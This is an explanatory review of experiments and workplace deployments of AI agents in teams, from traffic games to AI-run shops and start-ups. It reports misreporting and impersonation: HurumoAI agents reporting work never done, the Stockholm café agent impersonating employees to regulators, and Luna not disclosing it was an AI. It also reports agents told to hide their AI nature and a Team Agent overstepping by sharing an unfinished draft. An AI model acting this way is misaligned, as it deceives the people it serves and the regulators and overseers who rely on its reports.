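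To see how real audiences responded, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. In a direct comparison based on random assignment, ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time that people spent reading the report. Ju and Aral argue that the agent still helped, because it improved the text and ads with better text got more clicks. They estimate that this raised the click rate by about 1 per cent. But they did not assign text quality at random, so ads with better text may have differed in other ways too.

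People with an agent handed over much of the writing. The agent produced 58 per cent of the text, which Ju and Aral compare with 50 per cent for a human partner. However, the shares of two people always average 50 per cent, so that comparison can't show how readily people delegate to each other. The large drop in people's own edits is better evidence of delegation to the agent. Among people with an agent, those who delegated more submitted fewer ads, and their ads had better text but were more alike.

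Ju and Aral also conclude that people work better with an agent if they keep to the task, while friendly conversation helps human pairs. The evidence is correlational, and for productivity it is weak. They estimate that a person who sent the agent only messages about the task would submit about half an ad more than a person who sent no such messages. The correlations with text and image quality are stronger, but people who were already good at using AI may have written both more direct messages and better ads.

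### Few experiments have AI among several people

The agent in the advertising experiment had one human partner, which is typical of this research. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers that reported experiments on "human-AI teams", and 34 of them paired one person with one AI. Larger teams had either several people and one AI or one person and several AIs.

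Hughes and Habli call the largest category, with 18 of the 54 studies in those papers, the AI assistant. The AI makes a recommendation, and a person who could have done the whole task alone makes the final decision. In one example, an AI labels the breed of a dog in a picture, and the person accepts or changes the label. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) cites the review as finding that nearly half of the studies are of this kind, but 18 of 54 is a third. Hughes and Habli's figure of 46 per cent is the share of studies that would not count as teamwork under a strict definition. It combines the 18 assistant studies with seven in which the person and the AI had the same role, so neither contributed a unique ability.

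None of the reviewed experiments involved negotiation, because people and AI never held opposing positions. The review covers only papers from before April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in their title or keywords, so it leaves out studies such as the alliance game in which one person played against three agents. Even so, experiments with several people and several agents in one group are rare. The next one is unusual in having up to 15 of each.

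### Twenty drivers and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used a game in which 20 drivers choose between two identical roads each day for 40 days. The time a trip takes depends on how many drivers choose the same road:

travel time in minutes = 20 + 80 × (drivers on that road ÷ all drivers)

Every trip takes 60 minutes if ten drivers take each road, and 100 minutes if all 20 take the same one. Each day a broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before, then warned that this road might become congested because many drivers would probably see the message and switch.

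When all the drivers were agents running GPT-5.4 mini, the warning made trips much longer. In groups of 50, adding it to the tip raised the average trip from 64 minutes to 95. The agents' explanations suggest that each expected the others to move to the emptier road, so nearly all of them stayed on the crowded one. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. Yet the agents kept crowding onto one road for 100 rounds, even though they could see how long their own trips took.

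People did not respond this way. In 12 rooms without agents, 240 people received either the warning or a plain report of the previous day's travel times. Trips averaged about 62 minutes in both cases, and people chose the previously emptier road 51 per cent of the time. Some people nearly always chose it and others nearly always avoided it, which may have helped balance traffic between the roads.

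Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 rooms of 20 drivers and gave every driver the warning. Eight rooms had 5 AI agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. Another 240 people filled the remaining places, and they knew that some drivers were AI but not how many. In the table, the rows for 0 and 20 agents come from separate runs, and the "emptier road" is the one that was less crowded the day before.

| Agents among 20 drivers | People choosing the emptier road | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Average for all |
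|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 62 min | – | 62 min |
| 5 | 65% | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 91% | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |
| 20 | – | – | 96 min | 96 min |

The warning itself had no visible effect on people in the rooms without agents, though the study's title could suggest that it drew them to the emptier road. People came to favour that road only in the mixed rooms, where the agents had left it empty, and they did so more as the game went on. In the rooms with 15 agents, the share of people choosing it rose from 62 per cent in the first few rounds to 95 per cent in the last ten. They did this with little idea of how many drivers were AI. On average they guessed between 63 and 69 per cent, whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

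People could cancel out the agents' crowding only if there were enough of them. If ten agents take one road, ten people can balance the traffic exactly by taking the other. If 15 agents take the same road, the best five people can do is all take the other one, which gives trips of 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people. The observed averages of 80 and 44 minutes are close to this limit. The average for the whole group was 71 minutes, but someone who let one of these agents choose a road would have spent nearly twice as long travelling as someone who chose for themselves.

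The number of agents in a person's room was not fully random. Rooms that needed more people filled up first, so early arrivals were more likely to join a room with few agents. If early arrivals were, say, more experienced at online studies, that could explain some of the difference in people's choices. This is a smaller problem for the crowding result, since 15 agents that stay on one road will crowd it whoever the other five drivers are. People's choices also changed during the game, which supports the view that they were adapting to the agents.

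The statistical evidence has a similar weakness. Crowding rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of three rooms, which would happen by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time if the sets were independent. But some sets shared a recruitment period. Combining those sets raises the probability to 6 or 25 per cent, depending on how broadly the researchers group them. These are the lowest probabilities the test could have produced with so few groups.

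The choice of model matters more for anyone applying the result. The mixed rooms used one small model with its reasoning turned off, and the instructions told it to consider how other drivers might react. In tests with agents only, turning reasoning on cut the average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But a newer model is not a reliable fix, because GPT-6 Luna crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Who receives the warning also matters. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents that otherwise got a plain traffic report, warning five of them shortened the average trip from 71 to 65 minutes, because it made the agents' choices more varied.

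### Teammates that nobody announced

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three that had no AI members, one or two. Unlike people in the road experiment, who were told that some drivers were AI, these participants were not told about the AI members until the end. Each group discussed one of three tasks by text for ten minutes: ranking items for survival after a winter plane crash, judging an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car, or inventing a film plot. The AI members took part as full members of the group. Some had a supportive persona that encouraged others and looked for agreement, and some had a contrarian one that questioned assumptions and disagreed.

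In Yan and colleagues' experiment, people correctly identified an AI teammate 31 per cent of the time. They also mistook a human teammate for an AI 28 per cent of the time, so a guess that a teammate was an AI was very weak evidence that it was. In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, by contrast, 94.5 per cent of people with an AI partner recognised it. The difference is partly due to design, because Yan and colleagues told their agents to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never reveal what they were. They also counted "not sure" as a wrong answer, whereas Ju and Aral counted the midpoint of their scale as believing that the partner was an AI.

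The personas affected the groups anyway. Yan and colleagues measured psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up or make a mistake without being punished. It was 0.67 standard deviations lower in groups with two people and one contrarian agent than in all-human groups. A supportive agent made no clear difference. Raters who did not know which groups had AI members scored the discussions 0.59 standard deviations higher with one supportive agent and 0.86 lower with one contrarian agent. They scored whole transcripts, including the agent's messages, so we can't tell from the scores how much the people's own contributions changed.

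A worse discussion did not always lead to worse results. Each person did the task alone before and after the discussion. In the survival exercise, people who had talked with one contrarian agent improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, and those with two supportive agents improved by 0.62 more. Since opposite personas both helped, the benefit may have come from what the agents knew rather than how they behaved. The exercise is well known and has an expert answer, which the model may have seen in training. There were no clear gains in the other two tasks.

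The study doesn't show that these social effects are specific to AI. A person who argued with everything for ten minutes might also make others less willing to speak. Yan and colleagues could test this by giving some human participants the same instructions as the agents. They could also tell some groups about the AI, to find out whether knowing protects people from its influence. The main effects remained after they controlled for how well each person had identified the AI, but an experiment that varied disclosure would provide stronger evidence.

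### Opinions passed around a grid

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) studied how statements change as they pass through a network. They arranged 25 positions in a square grid and gave each a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. A participant at each position read its statement and those at neighbouring positions, picked the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to fit the group's views. A new participant then took over. After eight rounds, a separate model labelled each statement as for the claim (1), neutral (0) or against it (−1).

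The researchers measured polarisation by the variance of these labels. The variance is 0 if all the statements have the same label and close to 1 if they split about evenly between for and against, as they did at the start. The final variance was 0.45 with only people, 0.36 on average with only Grok 4 Fast agents, and 0.20 when people and agents each held half of the positions.

Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each and call the results preliminary, so the results are only weak evidence that mixing people and AI reduces polarisation. They ran the agent-only network 21 times, and the uncertainty they report implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3. A result of 0.20 would not be unusual even for a network with no people in it.

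The instructions also had a large effect. When agents had to give their own opinion instead of the group's likely view, their final polarisation averaged 0.57 rather than 0.36. The people and agents in the mixed network were predicting agreement too, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Low polarisation doesn't necessarily mean compromise either, since statements against the claim disappeared altogether in the mixed network.

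### Short tasks among strangers

Repeating such experiments is expensive, partly because researchers have usually had to build new software for each one. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform that Ju and Aral developed for running them. A researcher writes one file that specifies how many people and agents take part, who can chat or edit, and when an agent may act. The platform then runs the session and records every message and edit. It hosted the advertising experiment and a later one in which 2,500 people received different kinds of AI assistance while negotiating. Other laboratories can rerun a study from its file, or add a missing comparison such as people working alone. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that maintains the platform, so they have a financial interest in its success.

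Sessions of 10 to 40 minutes are long enough to measure how people first respond to an agent and to reveal some learning, as when drivers discovered the empty road. They are too short to show whether people stop checking an agent's work after months without an error, lose skills they no longer practise, or give a reliable agent more authority. Qadri and colleagues point out that the people in these experiments are often strangers brought together for the study. The Procter & Gamble experiment is a partial exception, since its participants worked for the same company and on real problems.

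Using strangers can also distort the comparison between AI and human partners. In the advertising experiment, the human pairs sent each other more social messages, perhaps because they had just met. Colleagues who have worked together for years know each other's strengths and can divide up the work with little discussion, so an agent that looks efficient compared with a stranger might have no advantage over such a colleague. People may also become wary of a stranger who argues with them for ten minutes, but value a teammate who has argued with them for years and has often been right.

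## AI agents inside working organisations

An AI agent in a working organisation joins people who have known each other for years, and keeps working with them. Most of the evidence from such settings comes from interviews, company reports and journalism, and little of it measures whether the agent was worth having.

### An agent with a colleague's access

The most detailed study is by Qadri and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind. They examined an agent they call Team Agent, which their own company had added to more than 20 of its teams. Over five months, it gave more than 11,000 responses in conversations totalling more than 41,000 turns.

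Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it the same access to chats, documents and code as a human colleague. Each team had a separate copy with its own memory. An administrator chose which folders the agent could read by default, and anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message or document to stop the agent from reading it. Its context for the group chat did not include what people told it in private.

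People could call on the agent by name, but it also acted without being asked. It reported software bugs mentioned in chat, scheduled meetings, created documents from brainstorming sessions and suggested that people move long exchanges elsewhere. It could also message people privately, for example about their tone. Its instructions were to be friendly and sociable, so that people would treat it as a teammate.

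The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. They chose some who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the interviews don't show how popular it was. Eight of the 17 had used it for a month or less, so the study is weaker evidence of long-term effects than its five-month length suggests.

The agent's developers co-wrote the paper. Other researchers chose the interviewees and analysed the interviews, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. This reduces the conflict of interest, although both groups worked for the same company. Nobody measured productivity or compared these teams with similar teams without an agent.

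### Habits that nobody had written down

One morning, developers on one team found that the agent had left comments throughout their documents. It had compared different versions and reported the differences as errors. The developers stopped their normal work to deal with the comments, most of which were false alarms. The developers knew that an old plan only records what the team thought at the time, but the agent treated every file as equally current.

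The agent made similar mistakes about people. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, although an executive would not be the one to fix them. When a colleague asked an interviewee how a poster was going, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft. It had permission to open the file, but the file's author didn't want anyone to see it yet. The agent also mistook lively debates for conflicts and offered to arrange unwanted meetings, which someone then had to decline.

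A less obvious problem arose when people asked for help in the group chat. The agent replied quickly, so colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the request, and the person who asked got no useful help. A company that judged the agent by how many requests it answered would count this as a success.

The agent also did some of its best work without being asked. It found a bug in a way that one interviewee thought no person would have tried. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that had been lost in the chat for a month, and the lead approved it. Making the agent less active would prevent some useful work as well as mistakes.

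Some of these mistakes look easy to fix. For instance, a team could label its documents as current or out of date. It is harder to write a rule for when a poster is ready to share or when a remark is sarcastic. New employees get such things wrong too, and the study can't show whether they would have learned faster than the agent.

### Teammate, assistant or software

People also disagreed about what the agent was and how it should behave towards them. People in two teams reacted differently when it privately objected to something a person had said. In one team, an engineering lead publicly told it to stop talking, and it replied in a private message that it would prefer to receive such criticism in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message, and one colleague concluded, "It has a feeling." In the other team, the agent objected to the language and mood of a sarcastic joke, which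 alarmed an interviewee.

One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns. A manager elsewhere said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Interviewees compared it to a new hire, a talkative intern and a failing apprentice. Its place in the hierarchy was also unclear, and one person described it as an intern taking orders from nine people.

Opinions about the agent's authority did not divide neatly between people who saw it as a teammate and those who saw it as a tool. The manager who rejected the word "teammate" could still imagine the agent usefully criticising a manager who behaved badly in the team chat when nobody else dared to object.

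Qadri and colleagues suggest letting each team set the agent's personality and limits. This would help where teams differ, but it wouldn't settle disagreements within a team. The company would still need some common rules, and one interviewee proposed a code of conduct for agents like the one for employees.

### Autonomy that has to be earned

New employees usually start with easy tasks and get more freedom as they prove reliable, but Team Agent could do almost everything from its first day. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one interviewee complained. Another learned early on not to trust it and stopped paying attention to it.

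Some teams imposed their own trial period. One gave the agent only low-risk tasks in the team's chat, where colleagues could correct it. Qadri and colleagues recommend building a trial period into the product, so that an agent gets more autonomy as it shows competence. But an agent could be excellent at finding bugs and still misjudge ordinary social situations, a combination that interviewees rarely saw in people. Extending its autonomy one type of task at a time would therefore be safer than extending it to all tasks at once.

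Interviewees were more patient with the agent if they felt they had chosen it. One who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked nearly everything it did unasked. Every team member had signed a consent form, and the agent could start private conversations only with people on an approved list. But one person it messaged couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to this, so signing the form evidently didn't ensure that people knew what they had accepted.

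Several interviewees felt watched. One compared the agent to Big Brother, and another felt a need to be "super positive all the time" in case it complained. Some moved sensitive discussions, such as hiring decisions, to chats without the agent. One suspected their team was using its chat less, but the researchers didn't check. The company's message logs could show whether this happened, especially if the company introduced the agent to different teams on randomly chosen dates.

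### Shops with an AI manager

In Team Agent's teams, people still ran the work. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, instead put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

Claudius lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shop expanded to New York and London and rarely lost money in a week. Anthropic had switched to newer models, improved the agent's tools and appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

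The chief executive, Seymour Cash, may not have helped. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius's judgement.

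Anthropic gives more credit to a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It also found it useful to have a third agent that only designed and sold custom merchandise, partly because that agent's role was clearly separate. These are Anthropic's impressions. It changed several things over the same period, so nobody can tell from the sales figures how much each contributed. Running similar shops with and without a chief executive would be a better test.

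The agents remained easy to fool. In a vote on what to name the AI agent serving as chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, to speak for a whole part of the company. Claudius believed this, mistook the vote for an election of a chief executive, and announced that a human employee had won the job. The two agents also nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, which US law has banned since 1958, but an employee warned them in time.

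Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them jobs after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It sometimes didn't tell them it was an AI unless they asked.

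People were more involved in the dismissal than that headline suggests. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

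Accounts differ on how Luna had treated the employee before that. The Next Web reports months of warnings and extra training, while Goryachev (2026) writes in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* that Luna gave no warning. On either account, Luna was too lenient rather than ruthless. Andon Labs also blames leniency for the shop's poor finances. The balance fell to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, though some of the money spent presumably bought stock and equipment that the shop still has.

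The shop also depended heavily on its manager. When two doctors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised staff to do so. Completing the purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, another agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas began displaying the agent's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. More seriously, the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, but revenue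 alone is weak evidence of profit.

### A start-up staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI to find out what running a company with AI colleagues would be like. Agents served as co-chief executive, as heads of technology, marketing and human resources, and as a junior salesperson (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*). They could phone, email and message Ratliff and each other.

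The agents built a working product that watches online videos for people tempted to procrastinate and emails them a summary. After nearly a year, it had some users but no investors, a result no worse than that of many human start-ups.

Ratliff's main complaint was that the agents made things up. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he describes agents phoning him to report work they had never done. He guessed that about 10 per cent of what they told him was false. These inventions also entered the agents' stored memories, so an agent could later treat them as fact. The agents also took a joke about a company outing seriously and exchanged about 150 messages planning it, which used up $30 of credit.

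Ratliff also hired a human intern, who knew that an agent would supervise her. The agents often forgot what they had asked her to do, so they couldn't check whether she had done it. A person with such a poor memory would struggle to manage anyone, however good their advice. Better records might solve much of this, as the shared record of tasks did for the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

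Project Vend, Luna's shop and HurumoAI all involved people who wanted to see what would go wrong. Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius, Andon Labs tests agents as its business, and Ratliff was making a podcast. They had good reason to report the strangest events, and ordinary employees might have given the agents less trouble. However, the people running these projects also repeatedly rescued the agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff.

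### Hiring, workload and rules

Some ordinary companies have given agents roles too. Lazzaro (2026) reports that ClickUp, a software company with 1,300 employees, requires staff who need a decision from the chief executive to discuss it first with an agent trained to stand in for him. He wanted employees to become comfortable turning to agents by default. The rule could save him time, but it could also add a step to every decision that still needs him. To find out which, ClickUp would have to count how many questions the agent settles and how often its answers have to be reversed.

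A wider study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and often got the most value from AI by reorganising roles around it. Anthropic sells Claude, and the sample did not include companies that had tried it and given up, so the interviews can't show how often reorganising around AI succeeds. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports another finding from the interviews, that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Team Agent's users also complained of feeling watched, in their case by the agent.

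Evidence on workload is mixed and mostly concerns AI in general rather than agents with a role. A global survey found that AI was increasing people's workloads while making work more collaborative (Tilo, 2026, *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds*). In March 2026, Fortune reported that time spent on email had doubled and focused work sessions had fallen by 9 per cent. The extra time on email could reflect more collaboration or more messages to check. Neither result separates the effect of AI from other changes at work, which would require a comparison with similar employees who didn't use it.

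Many employees also lack rules to follow. In a survey reported in *Using AI at work* (Sandle, 2026), six in ten respondents said their employer had no guidelines on AI or that they didn't know whether it had any. This gap is more serious when an agent can message colleagues and change their documents, because the agent then also affects people who never chose to use it.

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

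The software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would give AI workers official employment records, with training and performance reviews. It shelved the plan three days later, after confusion about what it would mean for human workers, according to 404 Media's *'AI Employees' Managed Through HR Software Is a Capitalist Fever Dream*. The dispute over whether agents can be members of an organisation has since become more practical, and much of it concerns responsibility, authority, access and the effects on human workers.

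The best argument for treating agents as tools is that penalties don't deter them, so calling an agent a teammate may let the people who deployed it avoid blame. If an agent is a tool, the person who uses it is responsible for the result.

That rule works poorly when nobody was using the agent. Team Agent tagged the vice-president in 16 bugs without any colleague telling it to. People who favour membership can argue that giving an agent a defined role, with a named person responsible for it, is more honest than pretending that someone was operating it. A separate account also makes an agent's actions easier to trace. When the agent in Stockholm wrote to regulators as if it were two employees, it created a false record of who had acted.

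Andon Labs combines the two approaches. Luna manages the shop, but the company legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and reviews serious decisions. Goryachev argues that a company can delegate authority to an agent but that a person must remain accountable. Both sides could accept this, but they would still disagree about whether the accountable person must approve each action beforehand or can answer for the results afterwards. Approving each action is safer, but it removes much of the benefit if, as one of Team Agent's users found, somebody has to watch everything the agent does.

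### Who may give it orders, and what may it see?

An agent with one user has a clear chain of command, but an agent with several may get conflicting instructions or orders from someone with no authority. Models in Yang and colleagues' tests mostly followed conflicting instructions less accurately, and an employee with no authority fooled Claudius. Defenders of the tool model would avoid both problems by letting each agent obey only one person and use only that person's permissions.

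But a coordinator is useful largely because it deals with everyone. A project manager who took requests from only one engineer would be little use to the rest of the team. Some of Team Agent's users also wanted it to challenge them, as a good project manager would, and an agent that only obeys its user can't do this. For an agent to serve a whole team, the company has to specify who can change its goals, who can only make requests, and who makes the final decision.

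Access to conversations involves a similar trade-off. The agent could find the lost design document only because it could read the team's chat. One interviewee also wanted the agent to use what people told it in private without repeating it, as a human project manager does. The developers had made this impossible by separating private conversations from the group chat.

The case for stricter limits is that discretion is difficult even for people. One interviewee said engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information they could share widely. Others worried that an agent with one memory across several chats would repeat something from a group of 20 to a group of 1,500. The tag that hid messages from Team Agent only worked if employees remembered to use it before saying anything sensitive. Giving the agent access only to the spaces it needs would protect people who forget, because it can't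 leak what it has never seen.

### Correcting an agent and removing it

People expect a tool to have settings they can inspect, but Team Agent's users corrected it by talking to it, as they would a colleague. One user asked it to respond less often and it agreed, but the user couldn't tell whether or where it had stored the instruction. When it made a chain of edits to a document, users had no easy way to identify and undo them all. Qadri and colleagues want workplace software to mark agents' actions clearly, give agents separate permissions and make their changes reversible.

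These controls would suit both models. A member that colleagues can inspect and roll back would be safer than one they can only reason with. Removing an agent is also easier than dismissing a person, and a team could remove Team Agent by taking it out of the chat. This is a good argument for trying agents as members, since a failed trial is easy to end, but it weakens as people come to depend on the agent. The employee who couldn't sell a mug while Luna was offline shows why a company should make sure people can do essential work themselves before it gives an agent control of it.

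### Skills and a say in decisions

An agent that takes over routine coordination may free people for more important work. Fortune (2026) describes a future firm in which people hold AI accountable for the work instead of doing it themselves. Supporters can argue that judging results is a better use of human time than scheduling meetings and filing bugs.

However, people learn to judge work partly by doing it. One manager on a team that used Team Agent wanted to keep some responsibilities for people so that they could improve, take on more ownership and advance in their careers. If companies also hire fewer people, as Anthropic's interviewees described, fewer may gain the experience needed to supervise agents later. None of these studies tracked employees' skills over time. A company could check for a decline by regularly having staff do some of the agent's tasks themselves and measuring their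 performance.

Employees may also lose influence. One interviewee wanted people to keep making the decisions because that is what employers pay them for. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams choose whether to adopt an agent and reserve some spaces and decisions for people. An employer might object that a company can't let every team veto a system that others rely on, but people who resent a mandated agent can avoid it, move their conversations elsewhere and withhold the information it needs.

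Qadri and colleagues propose treating agents as a new kind of non-human participant in organisations, rather than as tools or teammates. They argue that "tool" ignores an agent's initiative, while "teammate" implies feelings and social obligations that it doesn't have. Their description is more accurate, but a company that adopts it still has to decide who is responsible for the agent, who can instruct it and what it can read.

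### The Australian framework

A report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources offers one way to approach these decisions. In it, Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, divide groups of agents into three tiers according to who can govern them:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Ruth's, Tomas's and Ines's agents are in this tier while they share their department's cluster.
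- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. This would apply if the department shared the cluster with another company, because neither could change the other's agents.
- In open environments, agents deal with each other over public infrastructure with no central authority. Ruth's agent would be in this tier if it bought computing time from an unknown seller's agent on the internet.

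Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify each system's tier, find the controls that fit its risks and then decide whether to deploy it. Organisations that deploy a system should keep monitoring it and recognise which risks they can't control alone. Federated systems need shared agreements, and open environments also need public infrastructure and collective action. For governments, the report identifies who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can, but makes no policy recommendations.

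This framework is most useful for questions of authority between organisations. A company can quickly change its own agent's permissions, but it can't inspect a supplier's agent without the supplier's consent. The framework is less help with skills, workplace surveillance or how much say employees have, because it deals mainly with how agents affect each other. Team Agent's problems arose in a company that controlled the agent completely, so an agent in the easiest tier to govern may still not fit in with the people there.

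Reid and colleagues describe a control that would suit Team Agent's users. The software around a model can limit how much the agent does alone by requiring approval before certain actions. A team could start by requiring approval for every message to an executive, every shared file and every document edit, then remove each requirement once the agent had a good record on that task, and restore it if the record got worse.
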